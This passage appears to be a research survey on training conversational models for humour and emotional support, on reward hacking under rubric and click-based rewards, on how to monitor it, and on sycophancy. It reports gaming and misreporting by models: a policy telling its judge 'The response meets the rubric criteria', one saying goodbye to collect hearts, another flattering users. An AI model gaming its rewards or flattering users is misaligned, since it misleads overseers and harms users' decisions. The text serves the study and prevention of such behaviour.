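Developers can also train the model to predict what a person actually said next, without a judge or discriminator. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compared this method with a judge-based reward, using a 3-billion-parameter model and a collection of everyday conversations. The judge scored how closely a reply matched the real one in meaning and whether it included all the same information.

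The simplest version of prediction is supervised fine-tuning. In a second version, the model first writes some private reasoning $z$ about the conversation $x$. The reasoning earns a higher reward the more probable it makes the real reply $y$:

$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \log p(y \mid x, z)$$

Two annotators compared 100 of each model's replies with the real human replies and chose the more natural and appropriate reply in each pair. Replies as good as people's would be chosen about 50% of the time.

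| Training | Average log-probability of real replies | Wins against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Prediction with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training while the replies became wordy and over-eager. Reasoning made this worse, presumably by giving the policy more ways to satisfy the judge. The comparison is a little unfair to judge models in general, since this one was small and its criteria didn't include style. Gandhi and colleagues tried a style criterion but dropped it because the judge's scores agreed poorly with people's. The advantage of prediction over the judge is still too large to explain by chance, but the 2.5-point gap between the two prediction methods could be due to chance.

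### Should an assistant sound human?

In one conversation, someone says their cat has run away and they hope she will come back. The model trained to predict with reasoning replies that it is sorry, and that it has a cat too, who is very cute. Gandhi and colleagues present this as an empathetic reply. It is a reasonable prediction of what a person might say, but an assistant would be lying if it said this, because it has no cat.

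People's choices between ordinary chatbot replies offer some evidence on whether they want a human tone. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured that tone with GPT-2, an early language model. For a text $s$, their score is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

On a measure of human-like tone, "Hello!" scores above zero because it is more likely to follow "she said" than "it said", while computer code scores below zero. Across five large collections of human preferences, the replies people preferred had a less human-like tone on average. In the PRISM collection, the preferred replies were about 4% less human-like. Greetings were an exception, with the preferred replies about 3% more human-like.

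The differences are small, and tone may not have caused them. In several of the paper's examples, the less human-like reply answers the question, while the more human-like one offers to help and doesn't get to the point. Stronger models may answer directly more often, in which case people were partly choosing the better answer.

In a more direct test, Cheng and colleagues used DPO to make a model's tone less human-like, then showed people its replies beside the original model's for 500 prompts. People preferred the less human-like reply for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result suggests that an assistant can sound somewhat less human without displeasing users overall, but it doesn't establish that users want this. Some participants liked the original for being friendly, while others found the new replies more concise or objected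 to an AI saying sorry when it has no feelings. The prompts were general, and Cheng and colleagues note that people may prefer more empathetic language when they want emotional support.

Tone is only part of what makes a chatbot seem human to its users. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes. Almost 68% rated it somewhat or completely human-like, although they knew it was a chatbot. When asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether it understood their perspective and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth or consciousness. Much of what these users called human-like has more to do with how well the chatbot suits the conversation than with whether it could pass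 for a person.

In a second experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, the same team gave the chatbot more human-like traits, including a name, informal language, varied reply speed and more warmth. People rated this version as more human, but their trust and engagement did not rise in every country. A design that increased either in one country could reduce it in another, so a single setting for human-likeness would suit some users badly.

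An assistant can also be openly artificial and still be good company. In *Not Human, Funnier*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 32 people watch two short online comedy shows performed by an AI. One show came from a generic prompt to host a talk show with jokes. The other came from a prompt to joke about being a machine, which produced lines such as "My dream is just 404 not found" (404 is the error code for a missing web page).

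| Average rating | Generic show | Machine-identity show |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | 3.72 | 4.89 |
| Warmth | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Seeming human | 3.82 | 5.11 |
| Emotional stability | 4.32 | 3.86 |

The machine identity may not have caused the improvement, because only the prompt for the show with that identity asked for irony, exaggeration, a clear build-up to each punchline and pauses for laughter. One participant said they knew when to laugh because of the pauses. A fair test would have given the generic show the same comic techniques. The audience also tired of repeated complaints about how humans treat AI, and the study tested comedy shows rather than conversation.

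The results show that jokes about being a machine don't necessarily make a performer seem cold or mechanical. One participant found the machine-identity show "more human, even though it was clearly saying it was an AI". But a reward for passing as a person would probably train away such jokes, such as describing dreams as missing web pages, because people rarely talk about themselves that way.

Passing as a person therefore seems to be the wrong goal for most assistants. A developer can still learn from human conversation by choosing which features a discriminator compares, as Damani and colleagues did with stories. The features might include a reply's length relative to the user's message, whether it takes up the user's last point, and how often it opens with a stock phrase. The developer would leave out typos and personal anecdotes, and a separate check could give no reward to replies in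 which the model claims to have had a childhood or to own a pet. Beam's tone criterion follows a similar principle, as it penalised sounding robotic without requiring the model to sound human.

None of these studies trained an assistant in this way, and the result would depend heavily on which human conversations were used. Friends texting each other rarely explain how encryption keys work, so a policy that matched the length of their messages might reply naturally to the eleven-hours message but answer a question about encryption too briefly.

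## Detecting and limiting drift during training

Rewards often work at first and fail later, as when Echo-N1's replies grew longer and Beam's first conversational recipe collapsed. Developers need to notice during a run when further training starts making replies worse. They can't rely on the training score to detect this, because it usually keeps rising.

### Why quality can fall while the score rises

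Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is whatever the judge consistently overrates, such as long replies or stock reassurance, and noise is random error. By their definition, hacking happens when training raises the average bias while true quality stays the same or falls.

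Noise in the reward score mostly makes training less efficient. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked out the simplest case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where quality and noise both follow a bell curve. If the two vary equally, quality still rises by 0.5 points on average for each 1-point rise in the score. A fall in quality needs some other cause, such as a bias that the policy can exploit at quality's expense.

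Suppose a policy can raise its score in two ways. Improving its comic timing adds 0.05 to both score and quality early in training, but only 0.001 once the timing is already good. Adding a stock reassurance raises the score by 0.01 at any stage but lowers quality by 0.005. Early in training, the policy gains more from improving its timing, so score and quality rise together. Later it gains more from adding reassurances, so the score keeps rising while quality falls.

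### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern on early GPT-3 models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a large reward model as the gold standard instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

The simplest method they tested was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The more replies there are to choose from, the further the chosen one tends to be from the model's typical output. The distance is

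$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

and the true reward, measured from zero at the start, follows

$$R = d(a - bd)$$

$a$ sets how quickly optimisation helps at first, and $b$ sets how strongly overoptimisation counteracts that benefit. The table uses the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$.

| Distance $d$ | Replies to choose from | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
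| 1 | About 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | About 147 | 1 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | About 24 million | 0 |

True reward peaks at $d = 2$ and falls back to its starting value at $d = 4$. Between those points, the replies get worse but are still better than the original model's, so this is not yet reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

In practice, nobody samples 24 million replies to one message, but reinforcement learning can move a policy a long way without anyone choosing a large $n$. The curve for reinforcement learning had a different shape, $R = d(a - b\ln d)$, and the policy moved much further from the starting model for a similar gain, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the results well up to $n = 60{,}000$. Anyone using a judge of jokes would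 still have to measure the constants again.

They also found that a KL penalty, a common remedy, didn't raise the true reward at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping early. Reward models in their experiments hardly beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. That is discouraging for anyone who wants a separate humour reward for a small audience, although newer models may need less data.

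DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods like DPO follow the same curve as reinforcement learning. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### What policies exploited in rubric training

Four studies from 2026 looked for the same pattern in training with rubrics. They used medical questions, science questions and general instructions, and none trained a model to be funny or comforting. They are good evidence of how rubric rewards fail, but much weaker evidence of how soon a humour rubric would fail.

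In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge or a stronger one. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that three frontier models all rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
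| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The judge made three kinds of mistake about equally often. It credited replies that met only part of a criterion, inferred statements that the replies never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. Judges are prone to the same mistakes with conversational criteria. For example, if a criterion is "acknowledges the frustration and asks what happened next", a lenient judge may credit a reply that only acknowledges the frustration.

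The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but the rubrics were still incomplete. In the medical run, a panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without them, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a reply should contain, and under 9% to things it should get right or leave out. A rubric for empathy could easily have the same imbalance, because "names the feeling" is easier to write than a list of all the ways a reply can be patronising.

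A policy can also learn to raise its score by telling the judge that its answer is good. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on science questions, first by having it imitate answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, and then with reinforcement learning. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 75.2% of its replies claimed to meet the rubric or to be correct. One incomplete physics derivation earned full marks with the help of the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria." When the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

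A second model largely avoided this because its training started differently. It wrote its own answers, and the larger model gave it word-by-word guidance on them. Only 1.7% of its later replies were flagged, and regrading barely changed its score. For the final evaluation, the team also required the judge to quote the text that satisfied each content criterion.

Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately biased the reward so that they could tell when reward hacking began. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a reply had a chosen feature.

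| Feature that earned the bonus | Hacking began, health questions | Hacking began, general instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Step 68 | Not observed |
| Specific words | Step 91 | Step 116 |
| A fixed format | Not observed | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | Step 460 | Step 478 |

Within each set of tasks, the policy exploited a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers. Playful words often appear in good jokes, so a policy might learn early to exploit a humour judge that overrates them.

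### Removing part of the rubric at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges' scores throughout each training run. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much, served as the gold judge. Every 20 steps, both graded the same replies to questions from a separate benchmark. On medical questions, the gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

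The two judges disagreed from the beginning, and that gap is not in itself a sign of hacking, since one judge may simply be more generous. But constant generosity only moves a curve up or down. It can't make one curve fall while the other rises. (A gold judge whose own errors change as the policy changes could produce a false alarm, so the team also inspected the replies and found repeated headers and placeholder lists.)

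Their remedy removes a random part of each rubric at every training step and scores the replies on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only on steps that include that criterion. All the replies in a group are scored on the same shortened rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. The table gives gold scores for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria removed | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
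|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than letting any of the dropout runs continue. Dropout is most useful as a safeguard when developers can't check the gold score often enough to find the peak.

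Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, probably because too little of the rubric remained. Removing similar criteria together worked better than removing them independently. If "supportive" and "understanding" reward the same sentence and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed on only 25% of steps, and the sentence still earns a reward on the other 75%. Removing them together raises that 25% to 50%.

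Some of the medical benchmark's criteria are more relevant to conversation than others. With half the rubric removed, the final model met 44.0% of the criteria on awareness of context, up from 31.3%, and 35.9% of those on communication, up from 35.4%. So dropout may improve a model's attention to the user's situation more than it improves how the model communicates.

### Forecasting how fast a habit spreads

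A developer can estimate before a run which habits are likely to grow. The *Beam Model Technical Report* borrows an equation from population genetics for this. Suppose a fraction $p$ of replies end with a question, and these replies score $g$ standard deviations higher than the others in their group. Advantages in GRPO average zero, so replies with the habit have an average advantage of $(1-p)g$ and the others have $-pg$. Each batch pushes a behaviour in proportion to its frequency times its average advantage. That comes to $p(1-p)g$ for the habit and the same amount with a minus sign for the alternative, and the difference between them gives

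$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p), \qquad L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The constant $\kappa\eta$ describes how fast a model learns under a given training recipe, and Reflection fitted it on one completed run. A habit becomes more common if its $g$ is positive, becomes less common if $g$ is negative, and stays about as common if $g$ is near zero.

If $2\kappa\eta g$ is 0.5 and stays constant, a habit that starts in 1% of replies takes about 216 steps to reach half of them. Growing from 1% to 10% takes about 190 of those steps, and growing from 10% to half takes about 27. A developer who waits until the habit is easy to notice therefore has little time left to act.

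Reflection measured $p$ and $g$ from a few dozen groups of replies before reinforcement learning began. A version of the equation for reward predicted the reward gains in 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. There is less published evidence that the equation works for individual habits, although the forecasts did predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. The measurements can also miss rare habits. A habit that occurs once per thousand replies would be absent from 40 groups of eight replies about 73% of the time.

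How often a habit appears at the start of training is not enough to predict when it will become common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach cheating in half their answers. The learning rate, the order of the tasks and the number of answers per task all affected the timing, which also varied by chance between runs with the same settings. Forecasts can therefore suggest which habits to monitor, but they can't replace monitoring.

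#### Habits that leak from other training

Some of Beam's training tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. After training, it also asked needless questions in ordinary conversations. A forecast based only on chat prompts could have missed this, because the reward for asking questions came from those other tasks.

Reflection added two graders to the conversational reward. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions and self-validation, and the other penalised withholding content, such as by asking for clarification when the model could have answered. Each penalty's weight depended on how often human labels agreed with the grader. The penalties multiplied the main reward, so a reply that scored 0.8 and received a factor of 0.5 earned 0.4. Needless questions became less common. Penalising follow-up questions would need care in emotional support,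 where a question like "What was going through your head while she was presenting it?" may be the best part of a reply.

### The goblins

A playful habit spread much further at OpenAI. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The models were using the creatures in metaphors. A single "little goblin" could be charming, so the habit did not look alarming at first.

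The company later found that the words were concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in all other responses.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared replies from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with replies to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for replies with the words. That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. Model-written replies then went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which could teach later models the same habit.

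OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It was never offered with that personality, but it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to its coding tool, Codex. The company's search for similar words also turned up "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

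This is one company's account of its own product, without the underlying data. But the same-task comparison is good evidence that the reward favoured the words. The case is unusually relevant because the reward was meant to make a model more playful.

### Repetition across conversations

Mentioning goblins is a tic only if the model does it too often, so a judge that reads one reply at a time can't detect it. Suppose the model can choose from ten jokes, one of which scores 0.80 while the rest score 0.79. A policy that always tells the highest-scoring joke gets the highest average reward. The judge gives each reply 0.80 even if a user comes back ten times and hears the same joke each time.

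The KL penalty gives some protection. The best policy with this penalty weights each reply's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reference model tells all ten jokes equally often, the favourite's share rises from 10% to only about 11% when $\beta$ is 0.1, but to over 99.9% when $\beta$ is 0.001. However, a strong penalty (a large $\beta$) also holds back real improvement.

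A diversity reward within each GRPO group can discourage four versions of the same git joke in reply to one message. But it doesn't compare replies to different messages, so the model can still tell that joke to every programmer.

Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, show how repetitive an early chat model could be. They sent ChatGPT about a thousand requests for a joke, in ten different wordings, each in a new conversation. The most common answer, about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field, came up 140 times, or about one in seven.

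Newer evidence suggests that models can write with more variety than they show by default. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems by 16 open-weight models. The poems were often repetitive for common forms and topics, but for unusual prompts their variety approached that of poems by people. The paper therefore calls the models lazy and recommends asking them for something unique.

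Researchers have found outputs becoming less varied at more than one stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. But in an example from *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model trained with the standard loss answered ten requests for a funny joke with only five different jokes, including four versions of one about a chicken going to a séance. A loss designed to preserve variety gave more varied jokes, but one new joke, which warned against putting clothes under trees because of squirrels, made little sense.

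Measuring variety also requires a fair baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves and resemble each other on open-ended prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined many of the same replies and found that even those expressing different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7, where 1 is identical. Much of that similarity came from answering the same question in the same language, at a similar length and in a similar register. For humour, counting distinct punchlines is probably more informative than an average similarity score.

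A model with a varied set of jokes can still tell one person the same joke twice. If it picks at random from 25 equally likely jokes, a user who asks six times has a 48% chance of hearing a repeat. With 1,000 jokes, the chance is about 1.5%. To avoid repeats reliably, the system needs a record of what that user has already heard.

### A monitoring procedure

The schedule below combines checks from these studies. The intervals and thresholds are starting points to adjust after a pilot run. No study has tested all the checks together on humour or emotional support.

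| Check | When | Reason to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the frequency and reward advantage of known habits | Before the run | An unwanted habit has a positive advantage |
| Count words, opening lines, closing questions and reply lengths | Every step | A frequency doubles without an obvious reason |
| Score the same held-out conversations with the training judge and a gold judge | Every 20 steps | The gold score stays below its peak at two checks in a row while the training score rises |
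| Compare high-scoring replies from early and late in the run | Every 100 steps | Late replies share a feature that nobody asked for |
| Send the same requests in many new conversations | Every 100 steps | Distinct jokes or opening lines become fewer |
| Have people compare the newest model with the best earlier one | Every two weeks and before release | People prefer the earlier model |

Comparing early and late replies matters because a single reply can look fine. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested an automated agent that searched training logs for changes over time but had no access to the hidden bonus. It found all six cases of hacking and closely estimated when most of them occurred. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three.

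When a word or phrase suddenly becomes common, the developer can repeat OpenAI's test by comparing the reward scores of replies to the same message that do and don't contain the word or phrase. If the replies that contain it score higher, the reward is a likely cause. If they don't, the habit may have come from another training task or from the fine-tuning data.

The gold score needs enough conversations to detect a decline that matters. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the late average was only 3 points below the peak. A win rate measured on 400 conversations has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so noise could easily hide such a fall. With 2,500 conversations, the standard error is at most 1 point. Reusing the same conversations at every check also helps, because it removes differences caused by the prompts. But the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so the developer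 should test the chosen model again on fresh conversations.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured a cheaper signal that needs no gold judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, collected its replies, and calculated how much less probable those replies became when the rubric was absent. The gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In training with the weak judges, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score gave no reason to stop training. The measure could supplement the other checks, but it tracks progress towards the rubric and can't detect that the rubric is wrong.

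People should make the final judgement on humour even when the gold judge is a much stronger model, because the gold judge and the training judge may share preferences that people don't have, as the models in *Cards Against LLMs* did. The human raters should see several conversations from the same model in a row, or they too will miss repetition across conversations.

When a check fails, the developer should pause the run, keep the best earlier model and ask people to compare it with the newest one. If they prefer the earlier model, or can't tell the two apart while an unwanted habit is spreading, training should restart from a version saved before the habit took hold, with a changed reward. Each change can also remove something worth keeping:

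| Countermeasure | What it may suppress |
|---|---|
| Stopping early or a stronger KL penalty | Improvements that take longer to learn |
| A length penalty | Detail that a distressed user would value |
| A filter on words or laughter | Legitimate uses, such as a goblin in a fantasy game |
| A penalty on follow-up questions | Questions that help someone feel heard |
| Random removal of criteria | Restraint, if the rule against joking about real distress is sometimes missing |
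| A reward for variety | Running jokes, and sense, if strangeness counts as variety |
| A judge that must quote its evidence | Timing and tact, which no single line may show |

Developers can avoid some of these problems. A developer who uses Rubric Dropout can always apply the rule about distress, rather than selecting it at random, so that a reply that breaks it never receives a reward. Developers can also limit a penalty on questions to cases where human raters have found the questions unnecessary. Replies from the abandoned part of the run should be left out of the next model's fine-tuning data, or the habit may return even without the reward that caused it.

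## Testing whether users value the result

The last check in that schedule asks people which model they prefer, and their answer can depend on when and how the developer asks. Suppose the user whose manager took credit for their report asks what to do next. The model replies, "You have every right to be furious. Email the whole team tonight and tell them who wrote it." The user taps a heart, says in a survey that they felt understood, and sends the email. A week later, they wish they had waited a day before deciding.

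| What the developer can measure | In this example | How it can mislead as a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | A heart | Few people click, and a friendly ending may attract the click |
| Immediate ratings | "I felt understood" | Agreement is pleasant before its consequences appear |
| Later endorsement | "I wish it had told me to wait" | People who gave up on the model may not answer, and habit can change what the rest want |
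| How the user fares | A worse relationship with the manager | It has many other causes, and no single reply clearly earns the credit or blame |

Clicks and immediate ratings arrive quickly and cost little, so developers tend to use them in rewards. The other two take weeks to collect and are more useful for testing a finished model.

### Thumbs-up at OpenAI

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for being sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists several changes that the update combined, including better use of memory, fresher data and a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

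Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift. Neither account describes a version trained without the new reward, so it's uncertain how much the clicks contributed.

The model did well in offline tests and in the trial with users, but before the launch some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model at length, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI shipped the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

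The trial with users was a weaker safeguard than it seemed. OpenAI says it judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The clicks were also part of the new reward, so a model that had learned to attract them would do well on that measure even if it served people no better.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then promised to let problems of personality, reliability or deception block a launch even when trials with users look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously and sometimes offer an opt-in trial before launch. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight, but didn't explain how it would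 measure this.

### Hearts at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded Meta's chatbot for replies likely to receive a heart from users, and recorded the habits that accompanied this training. Users leave a heart on about one reply in 1,000. The team trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would receive one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version produced in live tests.

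They chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back. Users whose share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot will probably both leave hearts and return, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would make users more likely to stay.

The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, varied the weight on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

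| Measure | Weight on hearts 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% rise amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The significance test treated every prompt as independent, although one person can send many. The larger rise would still be significant if the true variance were eight times what the team assumed, but the smaller one would stop being significant if the variance were only a fifth higher.

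Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy learned to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving, and one high-scoring reply to a greeting was a farewell.

But farewells can't explain most of the gain. If "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, adding it to another 2% of replies raises the overall rate by only about 2%. The rest probably came from the model becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Filtering out "bye" would therefore remove the most obvious habit but leave most of the change.

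Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The lower-scoring reply ends by asking what is on their mind, while the higher-scoring one omits the question, says tough times are temporary and offers a list of resources. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two together.

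### Votes on Reddit

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used onlookers' votes to measure whether Reddit comments succeeded. They collected about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts and counted a comment as successful if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment or post it answered. A comment with 4 points therefore succeeds if it answers a comment with 10, while a comment with 300 points fails if it answers one with 1,000. They trained a small reward model to predict these labels, which it did with 71% accuracy, and used it to train six models, once on ordinary chat prompts and once on Reddit conversations.

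The models were meant to "read the room", and recognising jokes was one test of this. Training raised their scores from 0.49–0.51 to 0.50–0.54. Half the texts in the test are jokes, so even the trained models did little better than guessing. The test also didn't measure whether the models could tell a good joke at the right moment, and no people rated their replies.

The side effects were clearer. After training on ordinary chat prompts, all six models became less truthful on a test of common misconceptions, while their general knowledge barely changed. This suggests the votes favoured popular falsehoods and the models hadn't simply forgotten facts. The paper describes the loss as consistent in all conditions, but in its results three of the six models became more truthful after training on Reddit conversations.

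Scott and Roberts also built a reward model that took a comment's community and posting time as inputs. It predicted votes better than the original, but a 1-billion-parameter Falcon model trained with it turned out worse. The Falcon model's toxicity score fell from 0.058 to 0.041 with the original reward but rose to 0.100 with the new one, which also pushed the humour score below its starting point. Results for a second model were mixed. Posting time helps predict how many people will see a comment, but a policy can't learn from it how to write a better one. A developer therefore can't choose between click-based rewards just by checking which one predicts clicks more accurately.

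### Do people prefer replies that serve them badly?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

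| Effect of affirming replies, compared with disapproving ones | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +43% to +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −21% to −28% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher for quality, and in the live chats they rated themselves about 13% more likely to come back. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones.

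This is good evidence that a single conversation can earn higher ratings while making someone less inclined to apologise. But the comparison was with a chatbot that disapproved, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people more willing to apologise, not from flattery making them less willing. In the real conflicts, nobody else had judged who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel more certain. One of the experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, which made no clear difference to how people judged the dispute. That is mildly reassuring for a developer training a warm model, because it suggests that the harm comes from endorsing what the user did and not from a friendly tone.

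Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to be objective, one to be gently sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the one without special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. In separate studies, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions and 198 received feedback on emails they had written. Participants in both studies found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying.

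People rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, so extra flattery seems to bring little more approval. The final emails were also about equally good whichever version had given feedback. But each study had roughly 50 people per version, so it could have missed moderate differences.

People may not realise when a chatbot is flattering them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), participants solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most couldn't tell the two styles apart, and many who noticed a difference attributed it to how they had worded their questions. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described sycophantic replies as objective or fair.

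Sycophancy doesn't always make people's views more extreme. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that conversations with an ordinary chatbot made people's choices less polarised, even though the chatbot was sycophantic on average. A developer who measures only how often a model agrees with users could therefore misjudge its effect on them.

### Weeks and months of use

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest randomised trial here, which lasted four weeks. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a Llama model and asked them to talk to it for 5–10 minutes every weekday. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, through humour, expressions of emotion, talk about itself and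 interest in the user.

In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who measured only the first conversation would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold. Participants found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout, and they liked the moderately relationship-seeking version best.

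People grew more attached to the relationship-seeking versions even as they found them less appealing. Sadness at the end of conversations was about 6 points higher on average with these versions, and the gap widened over the month. These versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. A developer who measured later approval by asking "Do you want to keep talking to this model?" might reward attachment to a model that people were enjoying less.

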